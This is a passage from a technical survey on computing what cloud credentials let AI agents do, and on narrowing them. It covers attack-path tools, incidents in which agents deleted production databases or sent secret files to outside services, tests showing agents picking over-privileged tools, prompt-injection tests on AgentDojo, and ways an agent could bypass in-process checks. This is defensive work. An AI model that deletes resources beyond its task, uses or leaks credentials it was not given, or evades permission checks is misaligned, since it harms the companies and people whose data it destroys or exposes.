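The CloudExploit tool stores permissions as short lists. For example, (`u1`, `assumeRole`, `r1`) means that user `u1` can assume role `r1`. A list with four entries represents the power to add a permission, so (`u1`, `g1`, `hasPolicy`, `p1`) means that `u1` can attach policy `p1` to group `g1`. One kind of action passes permissions from a role, group or policy to an identity that can use it, and another adds the permissions that a controlled identity can add.

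Neither kind of action in the paper's formal model removes anything, so the model can't represent an attack that first deletes a deny statement, such as the one on `classified`. The model also lets each identity directly take on only one role in a plan. This allows chains of roles but can miss an attack that combines two unrelated roles.

Unlike the tools that look only for privilege escalation, CloudExploit can also search for ways to delete resources, copy sensitive data to a public bucket or encrypt data for ransom. For ransom attacks, it checks whether the bucket keeps old versions of its files, because the owner could restore those. Kazdagli and colleagues ask for an optimal plan because planners otherwise add harmless steps, such as reading a public file, that make an attack harder to understand.

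They say that earlier model checking shows only whether an attack exists, but Shevrin and Margalit's tool also lists the attack's steps. A planner does have the advantage of letting an analyst give actions different costs, although CloudExploit gives every action a cost of one.

In 14 companies' AWS configurations, CloudExploit found 507 users without administrator rights who could carry out at least one of its six types of attack. PMapper, the graph tool from the previous section, found far fewer, but it looks only for privilege escalation. Most of CloudExploit's plans had only two or three actions, including the choice of the compromised user, so many of the findings are things that users could already do directly, such as deleting a bucket.

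The researchers had to split each configuration by account, and sometimes into smaller groups of users, because the planner ran out of memory. They also left out several AWS services to keep the problem small, so CloudExploit covers 19 of the 31 paths in Bishop Fox's test setup. It found all 19.

### When some policies are hidden

A company may not want to show all its policies to an outside auditor. *TAC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023; revised 2026) describes one tool for complete configurations and another for cases where the company reveals only part of its configuration.

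Both tools start from 219 templates for ways permissions can pass from one kind of identity to another. In one template, for example, a user gains a group's permissions when somebody adds them to the group. The researchers derived the templates by reading the documentation for every AWS operation, of which there were more than 14,000. This is more systematic than collecting attacks as people discover them, though it still depends on the documentation and the researchers' judgement.

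The tool for complete configurations assumes that permissions only accumulate, so it can keep applying the templates until nothing new appears. It finished within 40 seconds on a real configuration with 251 identities and 2,826 permissions. Hu and colleagues argue that this approach avoids the huge number of states that a model checker may have to explore. But their formal model records only which permissions and relations exist, and doesn't represent deny statements separately. The tool gains speed by leaving out the kind of change that made the `classified` attack possible.

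In tests on 533 configurations, the tool found every known escalation. A language model generated 500 of the configurations from published attack techniques, and people checked each one. Another 31 came from Bishop Fox and two from companies. The tests show good coverage of documented techniques, but they don't measure how often the tool raises false alarms, because every configuration contained a real escalation.

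The tool for partial configurations shows the customer questions such as "Does identity 6 have permission 3?", which the customer can answer or decline. After each confirmed permission, the tool computes what else must follow. A neural network trained to find escalations with as few questions as possible then selects the next question.

| Questions allowed | Escalations missed in the 500 generated configurations |
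|---|---|
| 10 | 57% |
| 100 | 27% |

A hundred questions are at most 1.2% of those the tool could ask about one of these configurations, so missing only 27% is impressive. The tool also found all 31 of Bishop Fox's paths with 20 questions each, but those small setups allowed only 27 questions. In every test, a program that already had the answers responded in place of the customer. Real administrators might take a long time to find an answer, or might give a wrong one.

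### What "no path found" means

When any of these tools reports an attack, it can list the steps for an analyst to try in a test account. A search that finds no attack is harder to interpret.

| Method | What "no path found" establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| fixed attack-path graph | no chain of known edges leads to the target | policy changes that no edge represents |
| model checker, as tested at the bank | no modelled attack within 10 steps | longer attacks and actions outside the model |
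| CloudExploit | no plan in the part searched, if the search finished | attacks across parts or through omitted services |
| TAC with the full configuration | the templates don't lead to the target | undocumented ways to gain permissions and attacks that remove a denial |
| TAC with a partial configuration | the answers so far don't confirm an attack | anything hidden or not yet asked about |

The bank's security team received no result for 42 of its 141 requests. Shevrin and Margalit report that the target was unreachable in all 42 cases but don't explain how they established this. They also warn that the lack of a result doesn't rule out longer attacks.

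With an additional step called *k*-induction, their method could prove that no attack of any length exists in the model. The proof requires that the program find no attack within *k* steps and that the solver show that *k* safe steps in a row can never lead to an unsafe one. The researchers left this step out to concentrate on finding attacks.

When some policies are hidden, an auditor who wants a cautious bound can assume that every unknown answer favours the attacker. Suppose the auditor knows everything about `report-agent` and `deploy` except whether `report-agent` can assume `deploy`. The extended reach without a session policy is seven pairs if it can and five if it can't. The auditor should plan for seven, although TAC's tool for partial configurations would report no escalation until somebody confirmed the missing permission.

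## How far reach bounds the worst case of an action

A company that gives an agent a credential can work out which actions the cloud provider will carry out, even though it can't predict which ones the language model will choose. If the agent has no way to get permission to delete a table, it can't delete it, whether it tries because of a mistake, a misread instruction or an attacker's message. A computed reach can therefore give an upper limit on the damage, if certain premises hold.

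### The argument and its premises

Let loss(*a*, *r*) be the largest loss that a request for action *a* on resource *r* can directly cause. The argument assumes that

- the provider checks every request against the policies and refuses any that they don't allow,
- the analysis is sound, so the computed reach contains every pair that the policies allow, and
- the agent holds only this credential.

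Take any request from the agent that succeeds. The agent must have used this credential, since it has no other. The provider carried out the request, so the policies allow its pair, and a sound analysis includes that pair in the computed reach. The direct loss can't exceed the largest figure in that reach:

loss from one request ≤ max loss(a, r), over all pairs (a, r) in the computed direct reach.

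(If one request uses several pairs, the analyst has to count their losses together.)

The limit that reach sets on an action's worst case doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about withheld credentials, which an agent can't misuse however well it reasons. The limit doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs either. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. The most the agent could destroy would have been the same if it had identified the database correctly.

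If the analysis includes a pair that the credential cannot actually reach, the bound stays valid because the extra pair cannot lower the maximum. But the bound may be too low if the analysis misses a pair, since the missed pair may be the worst one.

Engineers often call the damage one failure can cause its blast radius. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, writes that blast radius follows from an agent's effective capabilities. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agent permissions, describes graph methods that define blast radius as the set of resources a subject can access. It also mentions a measure based on the authority an agent perceives itself to have. This may help predict what the agent will try, but it doesn't bound the damage, because an agent can be wrong about its permissions.

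### One action and a whole run

Suppose the tables in the `report-agent` example have the following sizes.

| Table | Rows | `report-agent` can delete it | `deploy` can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sales-reports` | 10,000 | yes | yes |
| `sales-archive` | 200,000 | yes | yes |
| `sales-orders` | 50,000 | no | no |
| `payroll` | 5,000 | no | yes |

Without a session policy, the worst single deletion destroys the 200,000-row archive. An agent can make many requests in one run, so the loss from a run can be larger. The extended reach bounds that loss, because the agent may act as other identities during the run.

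| Credential | Worst single deletion | All deletions in a run |
|---|---|---|
| with the session policy | 0 | 0 |
| without it, acting only as `report-agent` | 200,000 | 210,000 |
| without it, also acting as `deploy` | 200,000 | 215,000 |

An analyst should judge a request that obtains another identity by what that identity can do. The request to assume `deploy` deletes nothing, but it puts the payroll table within the agent's reach. An analyst who considered only the immediate loss would rate the request as harmless.

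Reading works differently because `GetItem` returns only one row per call. Over a whole run, the agent could read up to 260,000 rows from the three sales tables, or 265,000 with payroll. The session policy prevents every deletion but leaves the 260,000 sales rows readable. These figures are upper limits, since the agent would have to know the key of each row it requested.

The loss from a run can also exceed the sum of the losses possible from each permission alone. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read confidential documents and may send external email. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent send the documents to a stranger. A list of the agent's reach would contain both pairs, but scoring each pair separately would miss the danger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) adds that an agent without access to sensitive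 data may still have authority to approve someone else's access.

Muruaga proposes a check outside the model that compares each request with the session's earlier actions and refuses prohibited combinations. To test it without relying on the model's judgement, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in an agent's data, the check reduced the success rate of data theft from 75–100% to 0% in all four domains. It blocks only combinations that somebody has listed as prohibited, so this method also depends on people anticipating the dangerous cases.

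A single step in an agent's description may involve many requests to the provider. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes such a step on 26 February 2026. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records them in a state file. Because the state file was on his old computer, Terraform had created duplicates of existing resources. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates, then copied over an archive of his old Terraform folder.

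The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the production system of Grigorev's course platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`, and Grigorev didn't stop it because he thought this would remove only the duplicates. The command deleted the database and its automatic snapshots, the network, the server cluster and the load balancers. An analyst has to treat such a command as a run of requests, even if the agent's log shows one line, so the bound for a single request doesn't apply.

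### Why row counts don't measure harm

Row counts can understate the worst case. Reaching `deploy` lets the agent delete the payroll table, which adds only 2.4% to the 210,000 rows it can already delete. But losing payroll could leave the company unable to pay its staff, while it might be able to rebuild the archive from old reports. Reading payroll would also expose people's salaries without deleting any rows. To get a useful bound, a company therefore has to assign its own figures for the harm from deletion, disclosure and alteration, because its access policies don't contain them.

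The harm also depends on whether anyone can restore the data. One table in Grigorev's database had 1,943,200 rows, almost ten times as many as the archive in the example. AWS support found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console, and the platform was back about 24 hours later. The lasting cost was a support plan that added about 10% to his bill.

Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet who said that an AI agent with access to a production server deleted the finished season of a Swedish competition show. The backup system had failed, so the producers had to edit the season again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the loss to "the human factor" and denied that an AI agent had acted independently. A working backup would have greatly reduced the harm without changing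 anyone's permissions, whoever was responsible.

### Credentials that the agent finds or borrows

Agents often hold more than one credential. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, and other agents come across credentials while following instructions. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that NordLayer, a security company, observed through its monitoring product. An engineer had asked an AI assistant to examine some software changes, and the project's instructions directed the assistant to a file containing a GitLab access token. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

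In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. When a fresh copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. TechRadar doesn't report that the assistant used any of the extra credentials. But from the first session, an analysis of the GitLab token alone would have understated the assistant's reach.

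If *H* is the set of every credential that the agent can obtain on its machine, the reach that bounds a run is

reach(H) = ⋃ extended reach(c), taken over every credential c in H.

To compute this, an analyst has to read policies and also search configuration files, environment variables and saved logins. Any credential found through one of those identities also belongs in *H*.

Many agents also act through tools, programs that make requests on their behalf. A tool server may have its own credential, and the cloud provider then checks the server's permissions instead of the agent's. Suppose the company connects `report-agent` to a tool server that runs as `deploy` and carries out any table operation an agent requests. The agent's session policy would still prevent it from deleting anything directly, but the agent could ask the server to delete the archive or the payroll table. For the bound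 to hold, the analyst has to include `deploy` in the agent's reach or prove that the server refuses such requests.

A restriction on a tool server can also make an assistant's reach look smaller than it is. In a second case from TechRadar, a company's tool connection appeared to keep an assistant out of pages in Confluence, a documentation system. An employee asked whether an API token would give it another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked.

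*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent gets its authority. A user may delegate their own permissions, or the company may give the agent a managed identity. With delegation, the agent's reach includes everything the user has allowed it to do on their behalf, which may be much more than the task needs.

### The Kiro outage

A dispute over an AWS outage concerns delegated permissions of this kind. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, had caused an interruption in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report. Amazon published a reply that rejected much of the report.

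| Point | The Financial Times' account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | engineers let Kiro make changes | AI tools were involved, but by coincidence |
| What Kiro did | chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | the reply doesn't say |
| Length | 13 hours | "brief" |
| Cause | the agent acted without a second person's approval | a misconfigured role |
| Service affected | a customer-facing system | Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions |
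| Second AWS outage | confirmed by several employees | "entirely false" |

Customers use Cost Explorer to track their AWS spending. Amazon added that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the two sides disagree partly about which business it belonged to.

The Financial Times reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them, and Amazon said that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". If Kiro acted with that engineer's permissions, its action was within the role's reach, and the outage doesn't contradict the bound. The people responsible had underestimated that reach, and computing it beforehand could have corrected them.

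Amazon said in its defence that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. This also follows from the argument for the bound, because a role permits the same requests whoever uses it. But the bound doesn't give the probability that someone will use a dangerous permission, so it doesn't settle whether AI was to blame. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

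There is some evidence that agents use authority they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose a tool with excessive privileges in more than 30% of cases, even though a more limited one would have been enough. This is a reason not to treat an agent's unused permissions as harmless, though it doesn't show that people would have chosen better. After the December incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, which limits the use of permissions without removing them.

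### Permissions inside a database or cluster

The premise that the provider checks every request against its policies holds for DynamoDB tables, where reading an entry and deleting a table are both AWS actions, but not for SQL statements sent to a relational database. AWS policies determine who can delete the database server and, in some setups, who can log in. After login, the database checks each SQL statement against its own users and permissions.

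AWS has no action for `DROP TABLE`, the SQL statement that deletes a table. A credential whose only effective permission is to connect to a database may therefore be able to delete everything in it, if the database user it logs in as has enough rights. Prisma, which sells database software, lists a case in which a coding agent responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables. Cloud policies alone don't show whether a database login can delete tables or only read them.

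Even a read-only login may expose more than its owner expects. PromptQL's *How to Give AI Agents Safe Access to Warehouse Data*, also from a vendor, describes a hypothetical agent that joins customers' email addresses to their prescription histories in a single query. Administrators could prevent this with permissions on individual rows and columns, which they set inside the data warehouse.

Databases have their own permissions, and so does Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters of machines. An analyst can extend the graph to cover both by adding an edge from the cloud identity to the database or cluster user it logs in as. The analyst then takes that user's permissions from the system itself or, if they are unknown, assumes that the user can do everything there.

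### Changes after the analysis

A correct analysis can become unsound when somebody edits a policy. Access Analyzer's internal findings can take up to 24 hours to reflect a change, so an agent may act on permissions that do not yet appear in any finding.

The worst case can also grow without any policy edit. If the company creates `sales-forecast` with 300,000 rows, the wildcard in `report-agent`'s policy covers it immediately, and the worst single deletion rises from 200,000 to 300,000 rows. The worst case can also rise as the archive grows, even if the list of pairs stays the same.

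An analyst therefore needs to state when any bound holds. For a long run, the bound should cover changes that other people might make before the run ends, or the company should prevent those changes until then. If the agent can edit policies, the analyst needs to search over sequences of changes, as described in the previous section.

### Effects under another identity

A service may respond to one request by making others under a different identity. For example, CloudFormation manages each group of resources created from a template as a stack, and an administrator can attach a service role to the stack. According to AWS's *Forward access sessions (FAS) requests and permission evaluation*, CloudFormation assumes this role if there is one and uses its permissions. Otherwise, the caller needs permissions for the stack's resources.

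Suppose `payroll` belongs to a stack, and somebody lets `report-agent` delete the stack but not the table.

| Service role on the stack | Result when `report-agent` deletes the stack |
|---|---|
| none | AWS refuses to delete `payroll`, because the agent lacks permission |
| a role that can delete `payroll` | CloudFormation deletes the table, with its 5,000 rows |

The pair (`DeleteTable`, `payroll`) is missing from the agent's direct reach in both cases. The second result doesn't refute the bound, because the argument for it covers only direct losses, but the company still loses the table. An analyst can account for this loss by assigning 5,000 rows to the pair for deleting the stack, or by treating the service role as an identity the agent can reach.

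The cautious rule from the section on attack-path graphs, which counts every role that an identity may pass to a service, doesn't cover this case. AWS's *CloudFormation service role* explains that anyone with permission to operate a stack can use its attached role, even without `iam:PassRole`. An administrator can also change the role when updating the stack, so the agent's permission to delete the stack may have a larger effect the next day, even though nobody has changed the agent's policies.

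### Why the bound ranks credentials and not actions

The bound can also be too high for a particular request. It is a maximum over everything the credential permits, so it is the same for every request, however harmless. The table compares the bound with the number of rows each request could itself delete.

| Request by `report-agent`, without a session policy | Bound for the credential | Rows the request can delete |
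|---|---|---|
| read an entry in `sales-reports` | 200,000 | 0 |
| delete `sales-reports` | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| delete `sales-archive` | 200,000 | 200,000 |

A company with fifty agents can use the middle column to decide whose credentials to narrow first. Someone deciding whether to approve a particular request needs the last column. An alarm based on the credential's bound would go off every time the agent read a report.

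Scoring the resource instead of the action causes a similar problem. Muruaga gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1, and each session a budget that its actions use up. The resources still available are those within the agent's scope whose weight fits into the remaining budget:

available = {r in the agent's scope : blast(r) ≤ budget − amount already used}.

Muruaga proves that this set cannot grow when an agent delegates work to another agent, provided the second agent inherits the amount already used. But each resource has a single weight, so reading the payroll table and deleting it have the same weight. A separate limit on irreversible actions makes up for part of this. He also says the method doesn't determine "whether a single authorized action is the right one".

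If the bound is low enough, nobody needs to rank the actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) gives the example of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, whose sandbox lets users run it without approving each step. With its session policy, `report-agent` can't delete any table through its own credential, so the company doesn't need to review its deletion requests. The company would still have to decide whether it can accept the agent reading all three sales tables.

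### What an action's parameters add

An action-resource pair leaves out much of what a request contains. For example, AWS's call for deleting a relational database has one parameter for keeping the automatic backups and another for skipping a final snapshot. Their values don't change the pair, but they can determine whether the deletion causes a short interruption or permanent loss. When Grigorev asked AWS what had happened to his snapshots, he learned that the request had been to delete everything.

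For a pair, the analyst has to assume the worst parameters that the policies allow. For a particular request, the parameters are known, so the estimate can be lower. If *x* stands for their values,

loss(a, r, x) ≤ loss(a, r) ≤ bound for the credential,

as long as the pair is in the computed reach. The gap can be large. In a relational database, the same permission to delete rows covers a statement that removes one customer and a statement that removes all of them.

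Some parameters are harder to judge than an option to keep backups. A permission to deploy code covers both a corrected spelling mistake and a change that takes down an online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment" in March when some customers couldn't check out or see prices. The most important parameter in that request was the code, and predicting its effect requires testing or analysing it. Amazon also said that only one of its recent incidents involved AI. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a statement in which Amazon blamed that incident on systems that had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have", rather than on AI.

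Sometimes a command doesn't specify what it will delete. Grigorev saw the agent's plan to run `terraform destroy` and found it reasonable because he assumed Terraform would delete only the duplicates. The command didn't name the production database, so he would have had to check which resources were in the state file to find out that it would delete the database.

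## Checking and narrowing a credential before an agent acts

Few people would check every command an agent proposes as closely as Grigorev would have had to check `terraform destroy`. But a program can do most of this checking, and a company can do much of the work before the agent starts.

### From a credential to a decision

The check has five steps.

1. Identify the principal behind the credential. AWS's `GetCallerIdentity` operation returns the account and the user or role session. It doesn't return the session policy, so the program that issued the session has to keep a copy. This step also covers any other credentials the agent can find on its machine.
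2. Gather the policies that apply. The program can safely leave out a limiting policy that it can't read, but it has to assume that an unreadable resource policy grants access.
3. Compute the direct reach and then the extended reach.
4. Compare the result with the task in both directions, to find permissions that the task doesn't need and any that it lacks.
5. Let the agent proceed, ask a person, or issue a narrower credential.

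Suppose the company that runs `report-agent` accepts the deletion of up to 1,000 rows without a person's approval. The last step could then follow these rules.

| Case | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the request is outside the task | refuse it or ask a person | while summarising reports, the agent tries to delete `sales-archive` |
| the request fits the task, but the credential also permits something unneeded above the limit | issue a narrower credential, then proceed | the agent reads `sales-reports` with a credential that can delete 200,000 rows |
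| the task itself needs an action above the limit | ask a person | an administrator tells the agent to delete `sales-archive` |
| none of these | proceed | the agent reads `sales-reports` with a credential that can only read that table |

When narrowing the credential and asking a person for approval would both work, narrowing is better because the provider enforces the narrower limits even if someone later approves the wrong request.

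The intended use is the hardest input to get right, because no access policy contains it. An administrator can write it once for a nightly job, but a general-purpose agent needs a new estimate for each task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites research in which such estimates were sometimes too narrow and sometimes too broad. If a language model makes the estimate, it should do so before the agent reads any outside text, because an attacker's instruction in that text could widen the estimate.

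### What can run before each action

| Step | In advance | Before each action |
|---|---|---|
| identify the principal | list the credentials on the machine and in the tool servers | confirm which credential the request will use |
| gather policies | collect them from every account and note the time | add the session policy and check for recent changes |
| compute reach | build the graph and search for useful policy changes | check whether the request's action and resource are in the result |
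| compare with the task | describe each kind of task and assign losses | read the parameters and estimate the loss from this request |
| decide | set the limits and create roles for agents | proceed, ask, or issue a session |

A solver can answer a single yes-or-no question fast enough for a program to run the query before each agent action. Building a graph of a large organisation takes minutes, so a program would normally look up the stored result and recompute it when somebody changes a policy.

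A check before each action works only if the agent can't skip it. If the check runs inside the agent's own program and the agent can execute other code, the agent can send the same request directly to AWS. A narrower credential avoids this problem because AWS enforces the limit itself.

### Ways to narrow a credential

AWS advises companies to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, and to base its permissions on how much damage they could accept rather than on what they expect it to need. A company that writes its own agent can issue a separate session for each tool call, but one that uses a finished product, such as Claude Code or Amazon's Kiro, doesn't control the agent's code and can only choose and limit the credential beforehand.

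| Means | When the company sets it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| session policy | when a program issues the session | doesn't limit some direct grants from resources in the same account |
| permissions boundary | before the agent runs | restricts everyone who uses the role, including people |
| separate role for the agent | before the agent runs | a developer may configure a different role |
| service control policy | before the agent runs | applies to whole accounts unless it has conditions |
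| Google's credential access boundary | when a program issues the token | covers only Cloud Storage |

AWS's sample code for a session policy attaches ReadOnlyAccess, a ready-made policy that allows reading across AWS services, for one hour. For `report-agent`, this would prevent deletions but leave all three sales tables readable. A session policy that allows only `GetItem` on `sales-reports` would leave just the one pair the task needs. AWS also suggests resource-specific session policies like this.

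The sample has another weakness if the agent can run arbitrary code. The program hosting the agent uses its own role to assume a data role with the session policy attached. Code running on the same host could use the program's role to assume the data role again without a session policy. The agent's extended reach would then include everything the data role allows. The company can prevent this by issuing the sessions from a separate program that the agent can't control.

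Google's credential access boundary is similar to a session policy and different from the principal access boundary policy described earlier. A program exchanges a short-lived token for a weaker one, specifying which storage buckets the new token can use and with which permissions. A condition can restrict the token further, for example to files whose names begin with `reports/`. The boundary only covers storage, so an agent that also needs a database requires a separate limit on its database access.

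Creating a separate role for an agent prevents it from inheriting a developer's administrator access. AWS also recommends tagging these roles, for example with `Usage` set to `Agent`, so that a security team can list them and find any without a permissions boundary.

### Telling an agent's requests from a person's

Many developers let an agent use their own credentials, so both act as the same AWS principal. AWS can distinguish some of the agent's requests from the developer's if they come through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). At its 2025 re:Invent conference, AWS introduced a preview of four MCP servers that it runs itself. One of them can call more than 15,000 AWS operations.

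The MCP servers that AWS runs add two condition keys to each request they pass on. The key `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any of these servers, and `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name. An administrator can write a policy statement that denies deleting files when the first key is true. AWS adds the keys itself, so the caller can't forge them. A company that runs its own MCP server has to change the server's code to attach a tag to each session, and has to trust that nobody changes that code.

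The rule doesn't affect an agent that also has a shell, where it can run commands as the developer does.

| How someone uses the developer's credential to delete a file | `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| the developer runs a command | absent | allowed |
| the agent calls a tool on an AWS-run MCP server | true | denied |
| the agent runs the same command in a shell | absent | allowed |

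For an agent with a shell, the computed reach must therefore still include the deletion. In this case, AWS recommends either limiting the underlying role or removing the agent's access to general-purpose tools.

The keys are also easy to misuse in conditions. AWS's March guide includes a statement meant to let agents use EKS, its Kubernetes service, only through the EKS MCP server. It denies all EKS operations unless the key holding the server's name matches that server. An AWS "not equal" condition also holds when the key is missing, as it is when a developer calls EKS directly, so the statement would block that developer too. The version in AWS's guide to agent access patterns adds a second condition that limits the denial to requests made through one of AWS's MCP servers.

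Existing rules can also stop working. Companies could once block the AWS MCP Server by denying actions such as `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool`. AWS now warns that these deny statements no longer work and tells customers to use the new keys. If a company missed the warning, its agents' reach could have grown without anyone editing a policy.

### Checking tool calls with Cedar

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, has a gateway through which agents call tools. If an administrator attaches a set of policies to the gateway, it blocks every call that no policy permits. The policies are in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS created for access rules. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a policy has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope that specifies the principal, action and resource, and optional conditions. A company could let an agent read one table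 with a policy like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"ReadTable",
  resource
)
when { context.input.table == "sales-reports" };
```

A policy condition can apply to a parameter of the tool call, which allows finer limits than an action-resource pair does. For example, a company could permit a tool for deleting databases only when the call is set to keep the backups. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a discount that requires a platinum customer and an order of at least 50 items. The customer's status comes from a login token that the model can't change, while the model supplies the quantity.

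Cedar's analysis translates the policies into formulas, as Zelkova does for AWS access policies. AWS describes several kinds of mistake that it can detect.

| Example | Finding |
|---|---|
| permit a refund if the customer's tier is both Gold and Platinum | the policy never allows anything |
| permit a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or less than 100 | the policy allows every discount |
| permit refunds under $100 for gold customers, but forbid refunds under $500 for them | the second policy cancels the first |
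| forbid discounts on limited editions only for orders above 200, where all such discounts were forbidden before | the new version is more permissive |

The last change lets more orders get the discount, even though it adds a condition, because the condition narrows the exception. For example, an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount.

Administrators can choose what happens when the analysis finds a problem. AWS's *Policy create and update* explains that with `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, AWS checks a new policy together with all existing ones and rejects it if it finds any problem. With `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, AWS checks only that the policy fits the available tools and their parameters. AWS also offers a trial mode, `LOG_ONLY`, which records policy decisions without limiting the agent, so a company can find out which tasks a narrow policy would break before enforcing it.

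Administrators can describe a rule in English and have a language model write the policy. AWS then uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. This check can't detect every misunderstanding, because a policy that sets a refund limit of $5,000 when the administrator meant $500 still makes logical sense.

The gateway also hides tools that the policies would always deny. But Cedar controls only calls that pass through the gateway, and a permitted tool still acts with its own credential, so a company needs to narrow that credential as well.

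### Whether agents can work out reach themselves

An agent with read-only access to a company's policies can investigate permissions by running commands. In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in September on 28 cloud security questions about a real AWS environment. They compared Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with the Sola Security Brain, which organises a company's cloud data before anyone asks a question. They all work at Sola Security, which makes that product.

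The researchers scored the answers for coverage. A language model split each answer into individual claims and merged those from all three systems, with the systems' names hidden. It then rated each claim's importance for security and checked whether it accurately named the resource or identity concerned. In simplified form,

coverage = weight of the system's valid claims / weight of all claims in the pool.

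If all three systems missed a dangerous permission, none of their scores fell, so a score of 0.549 doesn't mean that a system found 54.9% of what was true.

| Question | Sola | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| average of all 28 | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Which roles can read the storage buckets? | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| What are the attack paths to privileged roles? | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
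| Who can decrypt the encryption keys? | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| What can the riskiest role reach? | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The three systems were almost equal on the last question, which is the closest to computing one credential's reach. Sola's largest advantages were on questions that require checking every resource or identity in the company. The test doesn't show how much of the difference came from Sola's organised data, because the three systems also used different language models. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that a coding agent with security instructions and more tools would be a stronger competitor. They also report that Claude Code cost about 18 times as much per question as Sola, but that excludes the cost of preparing the data.

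The most serious error was about storage buckets. Claude Code answered that no bucket policies existed and that there was no public or cross-account access, but it had sampled only 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets. The researchers reported that 65 buckets had policies granting everyone read access, although other settings might have blocked some of that access. Claude Code disclosed the sample size in a separate caveats field, not beside its conclusion.

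A random sample of 40 buckets would miss all 65 about 59% of the time, so finding nothing in the sample was weak evidence. An agent can help by collecting policies and running a solver, but its statement that no access exists isn't a sound analysis. The program that makes the final decision should be separate from the agent whose credential it checks, because a mistaken or manipulated agent could misreport the credential's reach.

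### How often agents choose the stronger tool

The earlier finding that six of 11 agents often used excessive privileges comes from Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios offers six tools, three ordinary and three more powerful, any of which can complete the task. At first, the ordinary tools return temporary errors, such as a failed connection. The researchers count a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a more powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

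The rate was highest for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9%, and was below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made the problem worse even for GPT-5.2, which chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. The rate fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one of the two models tested and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed at tool choice worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

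These simulations used tools that the researchers had designed to be interchangeable, so the rates don't predict how often agents misuse credentials in practice. The results still support AWS's advice to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, especially after an error.

### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes changing an agent's permissions as its task changes. The agent starts with few permissions and can borrow more from an issuer, a program outside the language model that hands out credentials. The paper's example is a coding agent whose user has 48 private and two public code repositories.

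| Part | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| baseline | permissions the agent always has | read reported issues in the public repositories |
| envelope | the most it can borrow unless the owner changes the policy | read and write all 50 repositories, open requests to change code |
| ceiling | permissions and combinations it may never have | deletion, or outside text together with private code and public writing |
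| lease | a time limit on a borrowed permission | up to 60 minutes for reading, 20 for writing |
| budget | a limit on how much it can borrow and for how long | 600 units, with 5 more each minute |

Each borrowed permission has a weight, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Apart from a surcharge for repeated requests, the cost per minute is

cost rate = s × (sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions).

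The multiplier *s* grows as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when the session holds one of the three parts of the combination above, and 3 when it holds two. The issuer refuses to grant the third part, however much budget remains. The agent can see how much budget a permission would use before it chooses an action, and it can return a permission early so that it stops using the budget.

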